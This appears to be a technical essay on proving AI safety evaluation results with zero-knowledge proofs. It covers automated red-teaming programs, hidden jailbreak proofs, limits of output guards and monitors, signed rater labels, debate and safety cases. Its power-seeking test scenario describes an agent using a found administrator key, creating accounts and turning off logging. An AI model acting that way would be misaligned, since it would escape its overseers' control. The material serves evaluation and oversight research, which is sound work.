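A circuit has a fixed size, so a claim about an agent needs a maximum number of steps, a maximum length for each action and observation, and a maximum running time for each tool. These limits can determine the result. If a model has a 1% chance of taking a forbidden action at each step, 26% of 30-step runs will contain at least one, compared with 95% of 300-step runs. Readers therefore need to know the step limit to interpret a claim that an agent took no forbidden action.

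As with single answers, the statement also needs a stopping rule, or the developer could end the transcript just before the forbidden action.

The parties should agree in advance how to count a run that reaches the step limit. In a test of dangerous abilities, an unfinished run may mean only that the agent needed more time. In a test of misconduct, an agent that spends all 50 steps reading documentation has had little opportunity to misbehave.

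### An attack program as a fixed computation

Adversarial testers search for inputs that make a model fail, and a program can do part of this work. It might start with a request that the model refused, rewrite it, read the new reply and rewrite it again. Let A be the attack program, r its seed and B its budget of attempts. The claim that the attack found no failure requires, for every i from 1 to B:

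> xᵢ = A(r, x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁), F(W, xᵢ) = yᵢ, and yᵢ passes the marking program.

Running a set attack program against the model is a fixed computation, so the developer can prove it. Proving the model's answers takes as much computation as in a fixed test of the same size, and proving the attack program's run adds to that. If the attack program is a language model as large as the one under test, the total roughly doubles. A tester who is allowed to see the answers can avoid this added proving by running the attack on their own computer and asking the developer to prove only the answers.

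Some strong automated attacks are harder to include because they use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output. An integer model has no useful gradients, because rounding makes its output change in jumps. The developer could run the attack on the native model and prove the integer model's answers to the resulting prompts, but the proof would not show that the developer had seriously tried to find effective attack prompts.

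The proof shows that this program, with this seed and budget, found no failure. Other programs or human attackers might still find one. A developer who knows the program in advance can also train the model to resist it specifically.

The forged quantum proof is an example of an attack that a fixed program would miss. Google's program tested whether the secret list gave correct answers on random inputs. The attacker instead looked for bugs in how the program read the list, and found one that worked after spending some time on another that didn't. The forgery still had to use 113 fewer quantum bits to beat both of Google's results. A paper published days after Google's announcement led the attacker to a 2003 technique that made this reduction possible. An attack program written before the announcement would have tried only the strategies its author had thought of.

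Human testers can still write prompts one at a time, and the developer can prove that the model produced each answer. This gives a proved list of unsuccessful attempts, but the proof does not measure how skilled the testers were or how hard they tried.

### Proving that a failure exists

When a search succeeds, a single prompt is enough to prove that the model can fail. If the weights are public, a tester can prove this without publishing the prompt:

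> There exist a prompt x of at most 200 tokens and an answer y such that F(W, x) = y and y fails the marking program.

Security researchers have already made proofs of this kind. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) proved they knew inputs that exploited flaws in older versions of common software, including the Heartbleed flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. Their method is meant for analysts who find a new flaw. Publishing the flaw would endanger users, but telling only the software's maker would let the maker ignore it. A tester who has found a prompt that defeats a model's safety training faces the same choice.

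A prompt that contains a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it would satisfy the statement for many models. To rule this out, the tester could also prove that the prompt and the answer share no long run of words.

If the weights are hidden, the tester cannot run the model. But if the developer attaches a proof to each reply, the tester can prove that it holds a valid proof of a harmful answer. The prompt is then secret from the public but not from the developer, whose server received it. The tester's proof requires a circuit that runs the verifier, and Solberg has built only part of one for Sable. The verifier computes about 4.2 million hashes for a text of 4,096 tokens. Solberg measured a proving time of 2.8 millionths of a second per hash, so proving the hashing alone would take about 12 seconds.

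### Why safety on every input has no short witness

The claim that no input causes a failure is much harder to prove. Trying every prompt soon becomes unaffordable for the developer. The following figures use Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary of 152,064 tokens and Sable's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token run, though shorter runs would cost less.

| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Cost of proving every answer |
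|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 152,064 | $9,700 |
| 2 tokens | 23 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 3 tokens | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | $225 trillion |
| 10 tokens | 6.6 × 10⁵¹ | $4 × 10⁵⁰ |

Testing every ten-token prompt would take about 2 × 10²⁶ years on a billion machines that each tested a billion prompts a second, even without generating proofs. Random sampling can bound the share of prompts that cause a failure, but an attacker needs to find only one of them.

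For some models, it is possible to prove a claim about every input without checking each one. If every weight in the last layer is zero, for example, the model gives the same reply to every input, so a proof that those weights are zero covers all inputs. For some networks, formal certificates also cover small regions of input. But there is good reason to think that no such shortcut works for all models.

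Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt, of length at most polynomial in the answer's length, makes a transformer give a particular answer under greedy decoding. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short witness that a computer can check quickly. If every "no" to this problem also had such a witness, NP would equal the related class co-NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The result concerns transformers in general, so a particular trained model might still be easier to certify.

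In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a text and accept or reject it. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such model, whether there is a text of any length that it accepts. The problem becomes solvable if the text has a maximum length or the model's numbers have a fixed number of bits, as an integer model's do. Even then, the time needed can grow exponentially.

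### Policies that no guard can enforce exactly

Those results concern the search for a bad input. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) examine the separate problem of deciding whether a given output is bad. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

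The theorem applies to a model that can produce every finite text. Such a model has an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always reaches the correct verdict in finite time. Such an algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can get the correct verdict on any text by trying prompts and seeds until the model produces that text, then reading the guard's verdict. If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because a guard with finitely many mistakes could be made exact by adding a list of corrections.

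Enforcing a ban on programs that ever perform a harmful action, without error, is an undecidable problem. For any program P, we can write a new one that runs P and then, if P finishes, deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes. An algorithm that enforced the ban without error could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

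A judge model is a guard in this sense. However, every evaluation written as a circuit limits the length of the answer, and Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply under such a limit. There are finitely many answers of up to 1,024 tokens, so a table of the correct verdicts for all of them exists, and a program that looked up each verdict in it would be an exact guard. But if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can take an arbitrary length limit and produce a correct guard for it.

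Limiting the length of a program doesn't limit how long it runs. In 1990 someone could have written a ten-line program to search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and delete every file if it found one. The correct verdict was "harmless", but nobody could have justified it until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem a few years later.

A limit on running time removes this difficulty. A zkVM can check that a program performs no harmful action in its first ten million instructions by running them. Amer and colleagues also prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on listed actions if it sees every action and can stop it in time. This favours testing agents by checking their actions rather than judging the text of the programs they write. But the ban covers only listed actions, and sending an email is an ordinary action even when the message is harmful.

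For any given pattern of outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted, so the theorem doesn't show that guards are often wrong in practice. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate, a pattern of use and an adversary. A proved test score can be stated in this form if the tester has measured the judge's mistakes.

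### Rewriting "does not seek power"

Some safety claims, such as "This model does not seek power," do not describe any particular output or action. The table shows one possible way to narrow that claim into a provable statement. Each row keeps the restrictions from the rows above it.

| Replacement claim | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| As an agent, the model gains no access, money or computing power that its task does not need | Its motives, and any influence it gains by persuading people |
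| This holds in a simulated cloud account, where the task is to repair a backup and a readable file contains an administrator's key | Other situations, and models that behave well because they recognise the simulation |
| The model does not use the key, create an account, raise its spending limit or turn off logging | Ways of gaining power that are not on the list |
| It does none of these things within 50 steps and 16,384 tokens | Plans that take longer |
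| It does none of them in 3,000 random versions of the task | Behaviour in fewer than about one run in 1,000 |
| The runs use the committed integer model, with seeds that the developer cannot choose | Differences from the native model, including its rarest choices |

The last version is a statement about committed weights, 3,000 bounded transcripts and a list of four actions. Proving the model's part with Sable would take about 330 GPU-hours and cost $830. Either the developer would also have to prove the simulator's runs, or the tester would have to sign the observations.

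More computing can recover some of the losses in the later rows by allowing longer runs and more of them. It can't recover the losses in the first three rows, because people have to write other scenarios, extend the list of actions and judge whether the list fairly describes seeking power. They also have to look for false alarms, since an agent might use the administrator's key only to replace it with a safer one.

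A failed test would be stronger evidence about the original claim than a passed one. If the model uses the key to give itself permanent access in even one run, that is direct evidence that it sometimes seeks power, though people might disagree about why. If all 3,000 runs are clean, the model may still seek power when it has more time, a different task or a less obvious opportunity.

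## Verdicts given by people

Some evaluations need a person to decide, for example, whether an agent that used an administrator's key was seeking power or repairing a fault. A circuit cannot compute that decision, because nobody can write a person's judgment as a fixed list of additions and multiplications. A circuit can run a model trained to imitate raters, but that is a judge model and is subject to the same kinds of error. A person's own verdict can enter a proof only as data, as a web page does, and the circuit can check where that data came from.

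### Labels with signatures

Suppose several raters read each answer and label it 0 for harmless or 1 for harmful. Each rater has a secret signing key, and a public register lists the matching verification keys. Rater j signs the label ℓᵢⱼ together with a hash of the prompt xᵢ and the answer yᵢ. A rule M turns the labels for one answer into a single verdict. The claim that the raters found at most k harmful answers is then:

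> There exist weights W, a random number ρ, answers yᵢ, labels ℓᵢⱼ and signatures σᵢⱼ such that Commit(W, ρ) = C_W, F(W, xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i, σᵢⱼ is rater j's valid signature on (hash(xᵢ, yᵢ), ℓᵢⱼ) for every rater j assigned to answer i, and the verdicts M(ℓᵢ₁, ℓᵢ₂, …) add up to at most k.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that this approach works in general. It treats a person, a laboratory test or the web as an oracle, which a computation can query but not inspect. The prover keeps every query, answer and signature in the witness and proves that the whole record leads to the claimed result, so the verifier never has to query the oracle.

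They also prove that some claims of this kind have no zero-knowledge proof without signatures. For example, suppose a table has a row for every possible drug molecule and a column for every laboratory test, filled with random passes and failures. A company claims to know a molecule that passes every test, but it could have picked any row and pretended that it contained only passes. To catch this, the verifier has to check a result in that row, and it can't request the test without learning the molecule. If the results are signed, the verifier doesn't need to request any tests.

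The signature should also cover the grading instructions, so that the developer can't reuse a label that a rater gave under different instructions. The rater's software has to compute the hash from the text on the screen. A developer who supplies that software could make it display a harmless answer and have the rater sign the hash of a harmful one.

Checking signatures takes little computation. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) uses a signature designed for circuits, which takes 4,218 multiplication checks to verify. Three signed labels on each of 500 answers would need about 6.3 million checks, which is negligible next to the work of proving the answers. *ZK-ACE* (2026) explains that common signatures take more work because the circuit has to imitate arithmetic that uses a different modulus from its own.

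The proof establishes which registered keys signed which labels about which outputs of the committed model. The labels may still be wrong, for example if the raters did not know the subject, did not read to the end, or copied one another. Three keys could also belong to one person, so whoever runs the register has to check identities.

### Three raters per answer

Suppose three raters label five answers:

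| Answer | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For labels a, b and c, the circuit can compute the majority as ab + bc + ca − 2abc. This gives 1 for answer 3 and 3 − 2 = 1 for answer 4. The total is 2, so the model passes if k is 2. If one flag were enough to make an answer harmful, the total would be 4.

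If three raters each misjudge 10% of answers and their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict is wrong for 2.8% of answers. But if none of them knows enough chemistry to see that a recipe would work, their majority verdict on it is no more reliable than a single rater's.

The circuit can also measure agreement between raters. Each answer has three pairs of labels, and 9 of the 15 pairs agree, or 60%. Since 7 of the 15 labels are 1, about 50.2% of pairs would agree by chance. A version of kappa for several raters is then (0.6 − 0.502)/(1 − 0.502), or about 0.20. As a fraction of whole numbers, this is 22/112, so the circuit can prove that kappa is at least 0.15 by checking that 100 × 22 is at least 15 × 112.

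The parties should choose the agreement statistic in advance, because different ones can give opposite impressions. Suppose all three raters call 96 of 100 answers harmless, and exactly one rater flags each of the other four. Pairs of raters agree 97% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero, because chance would also give about 97% agreement when nearly every label is the same. To avoid this problem, *SALSA* (2026) uses Gwet's AC2, which is about 0.97 for these labels. A test of a mostly safe model will usually produce skewed labels like these.

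How often people agree depends on the answers they are judging. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people agreed on 182 of 183 judgments about whether an answer was unsafe. *BabelSafe* (2026) deliberately used responses near the boundary of a safety policy, and individual raters matched the dataset's label on only 72.6% of them. The 17 raters in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) disagreed most often about whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, which wouldn't affect a count of harmful answers.

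*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) attributes some disagreement between raters to real ambiguity in the answers rather than carelessness. The labels alone don't show which caused a given disagreement. In the example, rater C may have called answer 3 harmless after spotting an error that makes the instructions useless, or may have missed the last paragraph. Raters could write and sign their reasons, and the circuit could check the signatures, but someone would still have to read the reasons to judge whether they were good.

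### Who reads the answers and who picks the readers

The verifier can work from commitments, but the raters have to read the answers. In a test of weapons knowledge, they therefore see answers that should not be published. In Chiesa and colleagues' construction, the signer sees every question and must keep it private.

Many people can have such access. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how contractors used Anthropic's models without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. A safety test needs far fewer people. Labelling 500 answers three times each, at five minutes per label, takes 125 hours of work, which a few vetted specialists could do in a secure room.

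If the developer chooses the raters, no outsider sees the answers, but the raters may depend on the developer for their income. The developer could also look for a lenient panel. Suppose 60% of qualified raters would call an answer harmful. The majority of a random panel of three would still call it harmless 35% of the time, so a developer that can discard panels would need fewer than three on average to get that verdict. To prevent this, raters should be assigned using a public random value after the developer has committed to the answers, and a missing label should count as harmful.

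Raters from the other side, such as a rival government, have no reason to be lenient, but they would learn the dangerous answers and what the model can do. They could also flag harmless answers as dangerous, and the developer couldn't rebut them in public without publishing those answers.

A third party that both sides trust avoids the most obvious conflicts of interest, though someone may still bribe its raters. If 20% of the pool is corrupt, a random panel of three has a corrupt majority about 10% of the time. A panel of nine reduces this to 2% but takes three times the labour. The two sides could instead appoint one rater each and add a neutral one, who decides every case where the other two disagree.

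Some systems give better raters more weight. *Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a zero-knowledge proof that an organiser has combined raters' committed answers correctly. In one of its methods, a rater's weight is the logarithm of everyone's total error divided by that rater's own, with error measured against the combined result. If three raters differ from that result on 1, 2 and 7 answers, their weights are about 2.3, 1.6 and 0.4, so the first outvotes the other two together. This reduces the influence of careless raters, but also that of a lone expert who notices a danger the others miss.

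### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some safety claims are about people, such as "This model does not help novices make viruses." *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested a claim of this kind with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in 2025, 77 could use the internet and leading language models, while 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with access to the models (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference was not significant (P = 0.759).

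If the developer had committed to the model beforehand, a proof could cover everything the model told the participants. The participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 65,000 in total. Sable's proofs would cost about $4,200 for a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B at 4,096 tokens per run. The trial's commercial models were probably larger, and 60% of participants with access to them uploaded images, which would need a separate circuit.

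A circuit can also carry out the statistical analysis. Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that at least four of the nine successful people would be in the model group if access to models made no difference:

> P = [N(77, 4) × N(76, 5) + N(77, 5) × N(76, 4) + … + N(77, 9) × N(76, 0)] / N(153, 9)

Here N(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. To prove that P is above 0.05, the circuit checks that 20 times the sum in brackets exceeds N(153, 9), which is about 100 trillion. Sable's prime is too small for numbers this large, so the circuit would have to split them. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published totals, so a zero-knowledge proof is more useful for showing that those totals come from signed records of individual participants while keeping the records private.

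The assignment of people to groups would also be easy to include. An independent statistician took the random numbers from a public beacon run by NIST, the US standards agency, at times that had been registered in advance.

In the laboratory work, a cell counter or a DNA sequencing company could sign its measurements, but the signature wouldn't show who prepared the sample or whether anyone helped. Four people in the internet-only group reported occasional use of AI tools. To keep the assessment fair, two couriers collected the samples and shuffled those from both groups before other staff measured them. The couriers could sign a statement that they had done this, but outsiders would have to trust them.

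Hong and colleagues also changed the plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered the amount of virus required for success by a factor of five because participants had received only small volumes of DNA. They also replaced the planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Timestamped commitments could show when they registered these changes, but not whether the changes were reasonable or whether anyone had already seen the results by group.

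A proof that P is 0.759 would not show that the models gave no help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also caution against using results from mid-2025 models as a worst case. A proof could show that the difference was not significant, but people would still have to judge whether the models are safe to give to novices.

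### Settling a long argument with few human answers

A review that depends on thousands of human judgments may be too slow to carry out in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a debate between two AI models instead. The first model writes out every step, including its predictions of what people would say, and the second points to one step it claims is wrong. The verifier checks only that step, asking a person if the step requires human judgment. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, asking a person one question could be enough to check an argument with a million steps.

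One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first model leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the second model objects, raters judge the study, and the first model wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

When human answers vary like this, the number of answers needed depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final result is to shifts in opinion. K is 2 if a one-point shift in opinion on every question can change the probability of the final result by at most two points. The number of answers grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. The published protocol takes 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples of the disputed judgment, which is about 20 million when K is 1. A usable version would have to tolerate much larger errors.

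The method assumes that people could in principle check the whole written argument, that the models predict human judgment accurately, and that one of the models is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some of the questions. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that the two models will be equally able and that one will be honest.

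Chen and colleagues use a single prover and spot-check the human labels it supplies. This works if a small share of wrong labels wouldn't change the result. Suppose a model fails if 20 of its 10,000 answers are harmful, and the supplied labels show five. At least 15 labels would have to be false to hide a failure, and having people relabel 1,800 random answers would catch at least one false label about 95% of the time. If the supplied labels show 19, one false label could hide a failure, and the verifier would have to recheck 9,500 answers for the same chance of catching it.

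Debate saves human effort, whereas a zero-knowledge proof protects a secret and needs every label to exist already. Chiesa and colleagues show that debate can't, in general, hide the witness. If both models know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it, and if only one does, the problem with the table of molecules returns. The reason to believe a debate's result is that a capable opponent found no mistake, while belief in a proof's result rests on cryptography and on the people who signed. A developer could prove in a circuit that two committed models debated and that registered raters settled the disputed step, but outsiders would still have to trust that the developer had not trained a weak opponent.

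### Safety cases and thresholds

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Reviewers could sign a verdict of "convincing" and a circuit could count the signatures, but the count would not show which objections the reviewers had considered. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while evading oversight. They found new concerns that affected how far the argument applied, but any approval an earlier reviewer had signed would have remained cryptographically valid.

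Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades the claims in its argument in words. It calls unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and supports this with claims that use the weaker grades "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". It also claims that Anthropic has considered the right threats. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries to express confidence in such an argument as a probability, and a circuit could do the arithmetic. If an argument needs three claims that are each 90% likely, the probability that all three hold is 73% if they are independent, and between 70% and 90% otherwise. People have to supply the three probabilities and decide how the claims are related.

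People must also judge whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A developer could prove the test scores behind this judgment, but no score by itself shows that a model could replace an expert.

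Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared this threshold met on November 10, 2026, because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A proof about Mythos 5.2's weights could support the system card's statement, but the declaration rests on a forecast about models that do not exist yet.

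Signatures can at least show who made such a decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders approve or reject them. A proof could show that both signed before a model was released, without revealing their discussion. It would not show that the recommendation was sound or the rules still adequate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that its rules were out of date and it was rewriting them.

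The circuit can compare the total with any pass mark k, but someone has to choose k, even in a simple test. Two harmful answers in 500 might be acceptable if the worse one is an insult, but not if it is a working recipe for nerve gas. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which consulted 166 experts, notes that it remains unclear which thresholds are appropriate and how to set them.
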